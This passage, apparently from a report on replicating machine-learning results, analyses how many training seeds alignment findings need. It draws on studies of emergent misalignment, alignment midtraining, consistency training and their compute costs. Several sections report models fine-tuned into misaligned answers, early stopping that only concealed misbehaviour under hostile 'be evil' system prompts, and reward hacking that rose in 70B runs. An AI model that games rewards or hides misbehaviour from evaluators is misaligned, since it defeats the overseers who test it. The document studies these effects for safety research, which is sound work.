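Papers make different kinds of claim, and a criterion that suits one can mislead about another.

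| Claim | Suitable criterion |
|---|---|
| This code and data produced this model | Identical output |
| The new recipe is better than the baseline | Pooled estimate with an interval above zero, plus the same direction in most reruns |
| The new recipe is better by about 4 points | Prediction interval, reported with the size of the pooled estimate |
| The change makes no practical difference | Equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance |
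| The original experiment could not have shown this effect | Small telescopes, with at least 2.5 times as many runs |
| The system reaches a given standard | The share of runs that clear the standard |
| The system can behave in this way | One verified case, or many runs if the claim includes a rate |

This section omits fixed tolerances because a tolerance is reliable only after someone has measured the noise, and a prediction interval then works better. A fixed tolerance is still reasonable for numbers that hardly vary, such as memory use or the output of a finished program run on the same data.

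Requiring the rerun to be statistically significant is a useful guard against false positives when the rerun is large enough to detect the smallest effect that matters. Interpreting a nonsignificant result then requires an equivalence test or the small telescopes method. The replication Bayes factor fits a narrower question, whether the rerun data are more consistent with the original effect or with no effect.

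The replication team should choose its criterion before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever one gives the verdict it prefers. The original paper should report the result of every seed. Without those results, the replication team can't calculate a prediction interval unless it assumes that the original runs varied as much as its own.

In the example, the second team can say that the two results are compatible and that together they favour the new recipe, by perhaps 0.5 to 5 points. The rerun modestly supports a claim that the recipe helps, though the chance that the first team published a lucky result weakens that support. It doesn't settle whether the improvement is as large as 4 points. A second rerun with eight seeds per recipe would have a standard error of 1.0 point, and the second team could report its result without averaging in the original 4.0.

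## How many training runs alignment findings need

Alignment papers claim that a behaviour can occur, that it occurs at some rate, that some factor causes it, or that some method removes it. A few thousand responses from one trained model may be enough to show that a behaviour can occur, but they are weak evidence about how often other training runs would produce it, what caused it, or whether a method removed it.

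### What each kind of claim needs

When a claim is about a training recipe, sampling more responses from the same trained models can't replace doing more training runs. Claims about language models in general also need several base models, however many runs each one gets.

| Claim | Trained models | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour can occur | One that shows it, and a control trained the same way without the suspected cause | About 3/r to see a behaviour that appears in a fraction r of responses |
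| It occurs at some rate | One, for a rate among that model's responses; dozens, for a rate among training runs | Enough per model to tell whether that model has the behaviour |
| A factor causes it | Several with the factor and several without, alike in everything else | Enough that response noise is small beside the noise between runs |
| A method removes it | Several treated models to show a smaller average; about 59 clean ones to show that fewer than 5% of runs fail | Many, including prompts that nobody used to develop the method |

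A misalignment "rate" can refer to responses or to training runs. "The model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time" describes responses, and sampling more of them makes the estimate more precise. "Fine-tuning on this data misaligns the model 20% of the time" describes training runs. If half of all runs produce a misaligned model, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 96 runs, and estimating it to within 20 points takes about 24.

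### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights to see how common it is. They call the effect consistent if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the control with both seeds. Two models met this standard, three showed a significant effect with only one seed, and six showed no significant effect with either. The twelfth, Llama-3.1-8B, has no result for its second seed, so the headline figure of 2 in 12 should be 2 in 11.

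The table shows the gap in average alignment score for the two consistent models, the three mixed ones and one of the six others. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a positive gap means the insecure copy scored lower.

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Paper's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
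| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | Mixed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | Mixed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | Mixed |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | None |

These p-values come from t-tests on individual responses, so each applies only to the two trained copies being compared. The whole study scored more than a million responses, but its code experiments on open models produced at most 46 finished models.

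A result that is significant with only one of two seeds doesn't prove that the seeds differ. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of about 1.06 and 0.89 points. The two gaps differ by 0.95 points, with a standard error of 1.38, so both seeds could easily have the same true gap. All three models with mixed results have positive gaps with both seeds. If a model had a real gap that each seed's test detected 80% of the time, exactly one of the two tests would be significant 32% of the time.

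The tests were also less precise than expected from 720 responses per copy. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation can't exceed 5, so 720 scores per copy would give the gap a standard error of at most 0.26. The p-value for Llama-3.1-70B's seed 100 implies a standard error of about 0.5, so at least one copy must have had far fewer usable scores, probably because Schreiber and Goldstein left out responses marked as code.

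The clearest sign that seeds matter comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the paper counts as unaffected. Its gaps under the two seeds point in opposite directions and differ by 0.70, about 2.8 standard errors (p ≈ 0.005). Across 11 models, the chance of finding at least one such difference by luck is about 5%, so this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Still, a team that used only seed 200 could have reported that insecure code made the model significantly better aligned.

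The paired results also give a rough estimate of the noise. Across the 11 models, the gap has a pooled standard deviation between seeds of about 0.53 points, including the noise from responses. Detecting a gap of 1 point takes two or three seeds by the rule for comparing a result with a fixed number, or about five with a t-test. Detecting a gap of half a point takes about 9, or 11 with a t-test. The noise varies widely between models. The two seeds differed by 0.04 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 1.36 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

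### What a few runs can rule out

Suppose a model shows a significant effect with half of all seeds. If two seeds are chosen at random, both will show the effect 25% of the time, only one will show it 50% of the time, and neither will show it 25% of the time. Two-seed experiments on the same model could therefore lead to different conclusions.

The study's yes-or-no verdicts don't show that the models differ from each other. Of the 22 tests on models with two seeds, 7 (32%) found a significant effect. If every model had that same 32% chance with each seed, about one of the 11 models would show an effect with both seeds, five with only one and five with neither. The actual counts were two, three and six. The sizes of the gaps, which the verdicts discard, do show a difference. DeepSeek-V3.1's gaps of 3 and 4 points are many times the typical noise, while several smaller models stayed close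 to zero.

Sometimes a training run gives only a yes-or-no result, such as whether it failed. If a fraction p of all runs show the behaviour, the chance that n out of n runs show it is pⁿ, and the chance that none do is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% bound excludes any value of p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely.

| Runs | If every run shows it, the true rate is at least | If no run shows it, the true rate is at most |
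|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

Two successes in two runs are compatible with a recipe that works less than a quarter of the time. That figure comes from a one-sided 95% bound. The usual two-sided 95% interval has a lower limit of 16%.

A behaviour that is absent from three training runs could still appear in most runs. As a rough rule, n runs without the behaviour rule out rates above 3/n with 95% confidence. The exact calculation gives 59 runs to rule out a rate of 5%.

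### More questions as well as more answers

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on which questions researchers ask. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original study's best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions its researchers picked after seeing the results. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own test of GPT-4o, the insecure copy scored 32 points lower than the control on a 100-point scale when asked for its wish, but only 2 points lower when a user complained about her husband.

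Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measured how much the number of questions matters. They repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the training data better yet behaved less harmfully, and recorded the largest difference in harmlessness within such a pair, on a scale of 0 to 100.

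| Number of questions | Everyday user questions | Questions designed to test for harm |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 4.1 | – |
| 320 | – | 2.1 |

The large differences at the top of the table likely arise because different runs misbehave on different questions, and 24 questions are too few for this to average out. The differences don't come from too few answers, since the models answered every question 50 or 100 times. Someone who compared two of these runs on 24 questions could have concluded that a learning schedule prevents misalignment, even though most of the difference would have vanished on a test with more questions.

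These runs differed in schedule as well as seed, so the table doesn't measure seed variance directly. But it suggests that the average result for this model and dataset is fairly stable between runs, since even the most extreme pair differed by only a few points on the longer tests. The financial advice also had a much stronger effect than insecure code has on most models. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, fine-tuning on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 open models, so an experiment on such data may need fewer seeds than one on insecure code.

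### Finding the cause

New seeds don't reveal that the two arms of an experiment differ in some way the researchers overlooked.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *An Emergent Mirage*, which studied whether emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and tested it throughout with eight questions, each asked 50 times. The first round of risky advice misaligned the model. About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to realign it, and it stayed aligned even when they resumed training on risky advice.

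The researchers later noticed that the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model a second time. Repeating the original experiment with a hundred seeds would have led to the same wrong conclusion, because every run would have trained on the same long safe answers.

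Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers claimed, although they reproduced the effect and don't argue that it is absent. They used one base model and eight questions and report no repeated seeds, so their study shows that answer length can mislead researchers but not how often it has done so.

For claims about model size, each base model counts as one data point. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and the gap caused by insecure code. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.89, and collecting more responses from each model would not narrow it much. They acknowledge that the two largest models may account for the result, or that it may reflect differences between model families. The size used for GPT-4o is also an outside estimate.

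The correlation rose to 0.90 when the training data was medical advice instead of code. So the pattern holds for another kind of training data, but the 12 open models were the same, so this did not test it on a new sample of models. Training several sizes from each of several families, with a few seeds per model, would separate the effects of size and family much better.

### Showing that a method works

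Schreiber and Goldstein mainly recommend stopping fine-tuning early. They saved checkpoints of each model during training and looked for the latest one at which the insecure model was not significantly more misaligned than the control. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, that checkpoint had already learned at least 90% of the coding task.

Five successes in seven cases are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 29% to 96%, and the seven cases come from only five models. The right time to stop training also varied with the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the latest safe copy came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other, when the model had learned only 75% of the task. A developer who chose step 24 from the first seed and stopped there with the second would have ended up with a misaligned model.

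"Not significantly worse" is also a weak definition of safe, because an imprecise test rarely finds a significant difference. If the tests during training were as noisy as the final ones for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, a copy with a gap of 1.7 points could still pass. That is larger than either gap that made Qwen3-235B a consistent case of misalignment. An equivalence test would avoid this problem, because a noisy experiment could not pass it.

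A method that works on ordinary prompts may only hide misaligned behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein gave two of their early-stopped models system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that told them, for example, to be evil. With this prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, nearer the control's 36% than the fully trained model's 74%. Under several hostile prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and well above the control's 21% to 27%. Early stopping therefore seems to have prevented the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1 and mostly concealed it in Qwen3-235B. The experiment included 11,520 scored responses but only two base models.

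### One seed per condition

Alignment midtraining is more expensive to replicate. Developers continue a model's pretraining on documents that describe the values they want it to have, and hope these values will shape how it learns from later fine-tuning. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the technique on models with up to 110 billion weights.

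In the main experiment, models assigned crews to trading voyages. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others read about dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. Finally, the researchers tested them on cases where the two conflicted.

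GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after training on 190 million tokens about the charter. When Baines and colleagues changed 164 (2%) of the later examples to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's, the rate fell to 13%.

Each figure comes from 3,000 decisions but only one trained model. Baines and colleagues say they used one seed for most conditions because more midtraining runs would have cost too much. They did repeat the last and cheapest stage, fine-tuning on crew assignments, to get five sets of models from the same midtrained versions of Gemma-3-12B. These repeats measure the variation from fine-tuning but not from midtraining.

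The paper's control models give a rough idea of the total noise. Their midtraining used only unrelated text, in amounts that differed between controls, and they then trained on the same crew assignments. The amount should make little difference to how often they follow the charter. The four Gemma-3-27B controls followed it 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time, a standard deviation of nearly 8 points. For the four Gemma-3-12B controls, the standard deviation was almost 5 points. Sampling 3,000 decisions from one model accounts for less than 1 point of either standard deviation.

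By that measure, the main result is reliable. The 77-point fall is roughly ten times the noise, and the same collapse appeared in all three main model sizes. One run per condition was enough here, and running different models was more useful than repeating one model several times.

Some of the smaller results are less secure. Baines and colleagues also tested whether models follow charter rules that they had read about in midtraining but never practised. Midtraining raised the rate of compliance from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% for Gemma-3-27B. If this measure is as noisy as the other, two controls would typically differ by about 11 points, so the Gemma gain could be due to chance. The paper reasonably describes both gains as weak or inconsistent, but a single seed can't show whether the Gemma gain is real.

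A second experiment, which taught models a fictional version of Python, has the same limitation. Its charts show 95% confidence intervals, but according to the caption, these come from one midtraining seed per model and one fine-tuning seed per condition, so they leave out the variation between seeds.

### Whether the same mechanism appears again

Some alignment claims are about a model's internals, for example that a particular direction in its activations produces misaligned answers. These claims also need to be replicated across training runs, because a mechanism found in one model may be either a general feature of the training recipe or an accident of a single run.

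Turner and colleagues (2025) reported that in a similar experiment the trained weights changed direction abruptly, and that this turn signalled the start of misalignment. Rao and colleagues looked for the same turn by comparing the changes in the weights over successive steps. They found a spike around step 200 in the first phase of training, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and no matching spike appeared in the later phases. A single run without the signal is enough to show that the signal isn't universal, but estimating how often it appears takes more runs.

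Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, extracted such directions by subtracting a model's average internal state during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones. Adding the direction to the original model's activations made it give misaligned answers too. The directions from models trained on three kinds of data were almost unrelated, whereas earlier work on emergent misalignment had found that directions from different datasets were similar (a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions).

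Both comparisons changed the training data, so neither shows whether a direction recurs when only the seed changes. They also depend on the models sharing the same pretrained weights, which makes their internal states comparable. Two models pretrained from different random weights can represent the same concept in different directions, so a researcher first has to match the directions, for instance by checking which inputs activate each one. A direction that recurs across fine-tuning seeds is therefore good evidence about one base model but weaker evidence about language models in general.

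A practical test would be to extract the direction from one run and add it to a model trained with another seed. If it changes the second model's behaviour in the same way, the mechanism is present in more than one run.

### Whether one model is enough

Researchers who demonstrate a new failure can reply that they don't need these extra runs, because they claim only that the failure is possible, and one model that fails proves it.

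Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmless examples, such as advice to choose farm animals by sex for breeding, and then asked them about fairness between men and women at work. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29–51% afterwards, depending on the model. The researchers describe no repeated seeds in the paper's main text, but an increase this large in all four models is very unlikely to be chance. Their evidence is enough to show that this phenomenon, which they call context confusion, can happen.

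The reply is weaker when the effect is closer in size to the noise. The same study trained models on descriptions of risky acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs, and tested them on questions about people's physical safety. For Llama-3-8B, misaligned answers rose from 20.9% to 27.2%. Training the same model on the data about farm animals or about data sharing lowered the rate to 11.7% and 10.4%, respectively. Fine-tuning on unrelated material can evidently move the rate by about 10 points, so a comparison with the untrained model doesn't isolate the effect of the risky descriptions. Models fine-tuned on unrelated material are a better control, and the rise relative to them is about 16 points. A few more seeds would show how much of that rise is stable across runs.

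One misbehaving model shows that a failure is possible, but how often to expect it depends on how many models the team trained. If the team trained one model and it misbehaved, the true rate is probably at least 5%. If the team trained 20 and reported only the one that misbehaved, the rate could be well under 1%. A reader who doesn't know about the other 19 would expect to reproduce the failure.

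A claim that training can produce a behaviour is hard to refute with a few reruns. If 30% of training runs produce the behaviour, three reruns will all miss it about a third of the time. Three reruns without the behaviour are therefore no reason to withdraw the claim, though they do limit how common the behaviour is likely to be.

One example is enough to show that fine-tuning on insecure code can misalign a model, but people usually claim more than that. A company deciding whether its own fine-tuning is dangerous needs to know how often this happens, in which models and why. For insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein's study found a large, consistent effect in the biggest models and little or none in most of the small ones, which a single example from GPT-4o could not have shown.

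An existence proof can matter even when the rate is low. If 1% of fine-tuning runs produced a dangerous model, a service that ran 10,000 fine-tuning jobs would produce about 100 dangerous models. A team that tested three runs would almost certainly see none.

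## What repeated runs cost in compute

A researcher who repeats an experiment pays for every trained model and for every response that each model gives:

cost = arms × seeds × (training cost + responses per model × cost per response)

The power formula sets the number of seeds, so detecting an effect half as large makes the whole bill four times as big.

### Three bills at current prices

GPU rental accounts for most of the training cost. In mid-October 2026, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). On 1 October, the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 for an H100 and $5.40 for the newer H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Prices differ so much between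 chips, providers and contracts that S&P Global Energy has started to publish daily assessments. The estimates below use $3.53 for an H100 and $5.40 for an H200.

The cheapest case is a 30-minute fine-tune on one H100, like those Anthropic's automated researchers ran, at $1.77 per model. Thinking Machines Lab's test generated 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-weight model in 26 seconds, which would cost about 3 cents on a rented GPU. Scoring the answers with a commercial model usually costs more. At an assumed 0.1 cents per score, generating and scoring 1,000 responses costs about $1.03. An experiment with two arms and five seeds per arm then costs 2 × 5 × ($1.77 + $1.03) = $28, and 20 seeds per arm cost $112.

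*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) reports training times for larger models. The researchers fine-tuned open models to misbehave, then measured whether the misbehaviour grew or shrank after consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts. One fine-tune of an 8B model (8 billion weights) took about 20 minutes on two H200 GPUs and cost $3.60. The 70B models needed four GPUs for about three times as long, which comes to about 4 GPU-hours, or $21.60.

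Pretraining is far more expensive. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured for ordinary PyTorch on 48 H100s, training a model like Open-1B on 400 billion tokens would take about 4,700 GPU-hours, or $16,600. (Their actual run, which was bitwise reproducible, used about 34,000 GPU-hours.) Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a 70B model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7.7 million GPU-hours.

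| Experiment | GPU-hours per model | One model | Two arms, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute fine-tune | 0.5 | $1.77 | $18 |
| 70B fine-tune | 4 | $21.60 | $216 |
| Pretraining, 1.6B | 4,700 | $16,600 | $166,000 |
| Pretraining, 70B | 7.7 million | $27 million | $270 million |

These figures exclude responses, failed runs and the discounts that large customers negotiate. Even so, the same ten-model design costs less than the price of a meal in one case and more than most research organisations' annual budget in another.

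The compute needed for repeated runs also depends on the training method. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to make a small reasoning model safer. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of the model's own answers took about a seventh of the time of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates new answers throughout training. A researcher could fine-tune with about seven seeds in the time GRPO takes for one, but testing a claim about reinforcement learning would still require reinforcement learning runs.

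### Splitting a budget between models and responses

The cheapest balance between seeds and responses follows from the variance of an arm's average, which for S models with m responses each is

σ_b² / S + σ_w² / (S × m)

where σ_b is the spread between models and σ_w the spread between responses. Write T for the cost of training a model and R for the cost of a response. A budget B per arm pays for S = B / (T + mR) models. Putting this into the variance formula gives

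(T + mR) × (σ_b² + σ_w²/m) / B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on m. One, mRσ_b², grows with the number of responses, and the other, Tσ_w²/m, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

m = √[(T / R) × (σ_w² / σ_b²)]

The best number of responses per model does not depend on the budget B, so a researcher with more money should keep that number the same and train more models.

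Suppose training a model takes as much compute as generating 10,000 responses, and the standard deviation is 30 points between responses and 3 points between models. Then the most efficient number of responses per model is m = √(10,000 × 900/9) = 1,000. The table shows options for a compute budget equal to 220,000 responses per arm.

| Responses per model | Models | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
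| 100 | 21 | 0.93 |
| 300 | 21 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.70 |
| 3,000 | 16 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 210,000 | 1 | 3.00 |

A rough guess at m, the number of responses per model, is good enough, since being wrong by a factor of three adds less than 10% to the standard error. Spending nearly the whole budget on one model makes the standard error more than four times as large. Once each model has 1,000 responses, extra money is better spent on new seeds. With 20 models, going from 1,000 to 10,000 responses each would raise the bill by 82% and cut the standard error by only 4%, while spending that money on new seeds would cut it by about 26%.

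Paying a judge to score responses lowers the best number of responses to sample per model. Suppose a recipe produces models that misbehave in 20% of responses on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between models, and each fine-tune costs $1.77. The formula gives about 2,100 responses per model if responses cost only GPU time, and about 330 if a judge also charges 0.1 cents per score.

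Africa and Mani's test for emergent misalignment seems to go far beyond this. Their protocol asks each model 56 questions 1,000 times each, and GPT-4o scores every answer once for alignment and once for coherence. At the same assumed price, scoring one model would cost $112. The sweep times they report suggest that training a small model and applying consistency training took 1.2 to 2.4 GPU-hours, or about $6 to $13. With the variances above, the formula gives roughly 450 to 650 responses per model, so about ten answers per question would have been enough, and the savings could have paid for many more seeds. The variances are guesses, but 1,000 answers per question would be close to optimal only if models trained with different seeds were almost identical.

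### How many seeds researchers run

Researchers usually run fewer seeds on larger models. The table compares Africa and Mani's seed counts with those in Marosi and Antal's *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, which measured how much later a model learns a skill when developers withhold training data for it.

| Experiment | Model size (weights) | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
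| Consistency training | 7–20 billion | 5 |
| Consistency training | 70 billion | 1 |
| Withheld skills: board games, molecules, brackets | up to 64 million | 3–5 |
| Withheld skills: board games, molecules, brackets | 163 and 431 million | 1–3 |
| Withheld skills: web text, main designs | 300 million and 1 billion | 2 |
| Withheld skills: web text, main designs | 7 billion | 3 |
| Withheld documents: web text | 1 billion and 7 billion | 1 |

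Africa and Mani used only one seed for their 70B models "due to compute". The single seed matters because the 70B result was surprising. Consistency training reduced reward hacking in 58% of the runs on smaller models but in none of the ten 70B runs, where reward hacking rose by 23 points on average. Those ten runs tested five training methods on two models, with one seed each. Runs that share a model and a seed probably give related results, so the ten may amount to little more than two independent tests. Africa and Mani call the finding exploratory.

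Four more seeds for all 40 of the 70B runs would have cost roughly $6,000 to $12,000 at Nebius's H200 price. Repeating only the reward hacking runs would have cost a quarter of that. The team used a public supercomputer, though, so they were probably limited by their allocation of GPU time rather than by money.

In the study of withheld skills, the 7-billion-weight models that tested the main prediction had three seeds, more than some of the smaller models. Another test at that size, which had two seeds, checked a formula that predicted how far a model's knowledge of capital cities would lag behind. The formula missed by 0.14 on the study's log-odds scale, while the two seeds differed by 0.31. Without the second seed, the study could not have shown that the formula's error was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

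Many papers acknowledge that they report only one run. Some conferences require authors to state in a checklist whether their paper reports error bars or significance tests. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) answers no, explaining that repeating full pretraining runs is "often prohibitively expensive" and that single runs are common practice. *End-to-End Neural Modeling of EM Response and Design Performance* (2026), which trains networks to predict how components of radio chips behave, also bases its main results on single runs. It includes some error bars but states that they do not measure variation between seeds.

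Papers sometimes omit seed variance even after completing repeated runs. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) used three seeds for every method and reported the average and best result without error bars, though listing all three scores would have used no extra GPU time.

Picard wrote in 2021 that single runs had become common practice in computer vision as datasets and models grew. His own experiment, which trained models on small images with 10,000 seeds, took about 83 GPU-hours. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019), a guide to research on automatic network design, recommends using several seeds "if possible in terms of compute budgets". Its team sometimes had to run published code several times to match the published result, and suspected that the original researchers had been lucky.

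### Cheaper substitutes for a full rerun

Six 8B fine-tunes use as much compute as one 70B fine-tune, by Africa and Mani's figures. Repeating runs on the smaller model is worthwhile if the effect being studied is similar at both sizes, which it sometimes is. Marosi and Antal included only 10% of the examples of escaping check in the training data for their chess models. The delay in learning the skill, measured by the model's prediction error on other positions, changed very little between 9.7 million and 3 billion weights. Delays in models of up to 1 billion weights also predicted those in the 7-billion-weight models well.

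Other effects depend on model size. Baines and colleagues found that alignment midtraining changed the behaviour of models with 12 billion to 110 billion weights, but had no effect on a 4-billion-weight model at any of the three amounts they tried. A researcher who used only the 4B model would have concluded that midtraining does nothing. Small models are most trustworthy as stand-ins for larger ones when the researcher has tested several sizes and the effect changes smoothly from one to the next.

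The early stage of training often takes far more compute than the later one, so a researcher can save compute by fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained or midtrained model with different seeds. This misses the noise from the early stage. The budget formula works here too, with early-stage training in place of T and fine-tuning in place of R. If the early stage takes 100 times as much compute and both stages contribute equal variance, the best number is √100 = 10 fine-tunes for each early-stage model. A researcher still needs at least two early-stage models to estimate the variance between them. Marosi and Antal fitted one of their main results to 312 such continuations of only 27 original runs.

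Running three new seeds for each of the ten winning methods in Anthropic's search for alignment fixes would cost about $53 in GPU time, compared with about $8,500 for all 1,600 or so attempts. Rerunning only the winners corrects their inflated scores, but it can't show whether an unlucky runner-up was better. Rerunning the top five for each failure would cover the most likely candidates for about $265. If the baseline had only one run, it needs new seeds as well.

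Training for less time can make repeated runs of large models affordable. The 7-billion-weight models in the study of withheld skills trained on about 4 billion tokens. By the rule of weights times tokens, that takes about 200 GPU-hours, or $700. But a model stopped this early is far from fully trained, and very short training can also increase seed variance, as Jordan found with image classifiers.

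Researchers often simplify later training stages to save money, but this can also change the result. Baines and colleagues gave their models a tenth of the usual instruction training and left out reinforcement learning from human feedback. When they replaced the final supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in another model, the advantage from midtraining shrank from 34% to 8%.

Van der Wal's team has released models from ten seeds at each of five sizes, so anyone can study variation between pretraining runs using only the compute needed to generate responses. These models don't show how much results vary under a different training recipe. Most models are released with only one seed. Experiments that start from the same released model also share whatever was unusual about its pretraining.

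Replaying one training step of Open-1B on an H100 costs about 88 cents, though it doesn't show how other seeds would behave. If someone tampered with 1% of the steps, an auditor who replayed 300 random steps, for about $265, would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. If the tampering affected only one of the 80,957 steps, the same audit would have a 0.4% chance of finding it.

### New experiments or repeats

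Many researchers would rather use a GPU-hour to test a new idea than to rerun an old experiment, and this is sometimes the statistically better choice. Suppose a researcher has enough compute for 60 runs and wants to find the best training method. The methods' true quality and the noise are both normally distributed. The researcher can try 60 methods once each or 20 methods three times each, then keep the one with the best average result. The table gives the chosen method's expected true quality, in standard deviations above the average method.

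| Size of the noise | 60 methods, one run each | 20 methods, three runs each |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the spread in true quality | 2.20 | 1.83 |
| Equal to the spread in true quality | 1.64 | 1.62 |
| Twice the spread in true quality | 1.04 | 1.22 |

When methods differ a lot in quality, trying more of them once each is better than repeating runs of fewer methods. Repeating runs is better when the noise is larger than the differences between methods. When the noise and the differences are the same size, both plans find equally good methods, but the single-run scores would overstate the winner's quality more.

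The case for repeats is stronger when other work will build on the result. A lucky finding can send months of experiments in the wrong direction. Checking it first saves money if

cost of the check < chance the finding is wrong × chance the check exposes it × cost of the work it would waste

Suppose a finding has a 30% chance of being a fluke, and a check with five seeds in each of two arms would expose a fluke 80% of the time. The check takes 10 runs. If the follow-up work needs 100 runs of the same size, the check saves 24 of them on average. If the follow-up needs only 10 runs, the check saves 2.4 on average, and the researcher is better off skipping it. When a finding from models that take little compute to train will guide a much larger training run, it is nearly always worth repeating, because the check uses so little compute compared with the larger run.

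New experiments can also serve as repeats. If a researcher trains five model sizes with one seed each and the effect changes smoothly with size, the trend shows the effect of size and the scatter around it gives a rough estimate of the noise. This is a sensible plan for pretraining, where five runs of the same model are hard to justify. It fails when the largest model breaks the trend, as in Africa and Mani's reward hacking test, because the odd result could come from size or from the seed. Repeating the run at that size is then more useful than running a new experiment somewhere else.

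### When AI agents run the experiments

The formula at the start of this section leaves out labour, which used to be the main cost of small experiments. Suppose a researcher spends $1,000 worth of time setting up a comparison and $28 on computing. Doubling the seeds adds less than 3% to the total, so there is little excuse for running only a few. If an agent can do the setup for $20, the comparison costs $48 and doubling the seeds adds almost 60%. A new experiment also costs $48, so repeats are no longer nearly free by comparison. Cheap labour could therefore lead researchers to run more single-run experiments while agents are producing more noisy results to choose between.

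Agents help most with independent replication, because most of the effort goes into reading a paper and rewriting its code. The computing for a small experiment may cost only a few dollars. If an agent could write the code reliably, it would be practical to replicate many fine-tuning papers that nobody has time to check now.

Renting newer GPUs has become more expensive. Rental prices had risen since January by about 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200 and 120% for the newer B200, according to Andreessen Horowitz data reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median advertised price of the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while that of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of each change may come from which chips were on offer, since the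 mix of listings varies from month to month. Still, researchers who can rerun a small experiment on old chips have avoided most of the increase.

More compute doesn't give outsiders access to the private recipes of frontier developers. Baines and colleagues warn that their midtraining recipe rests on public information and may not match what frontier companies do. Africa and Mani suspect that developers already see effects like the ones they report in internal tests. Those developers also train many trial models before a large run, and could publish how much the results vary between seeds without revealing the full recipe. Outsiders, who can't measure this noise themselves, could then judge whether a result from one frontier training run exceeds it.
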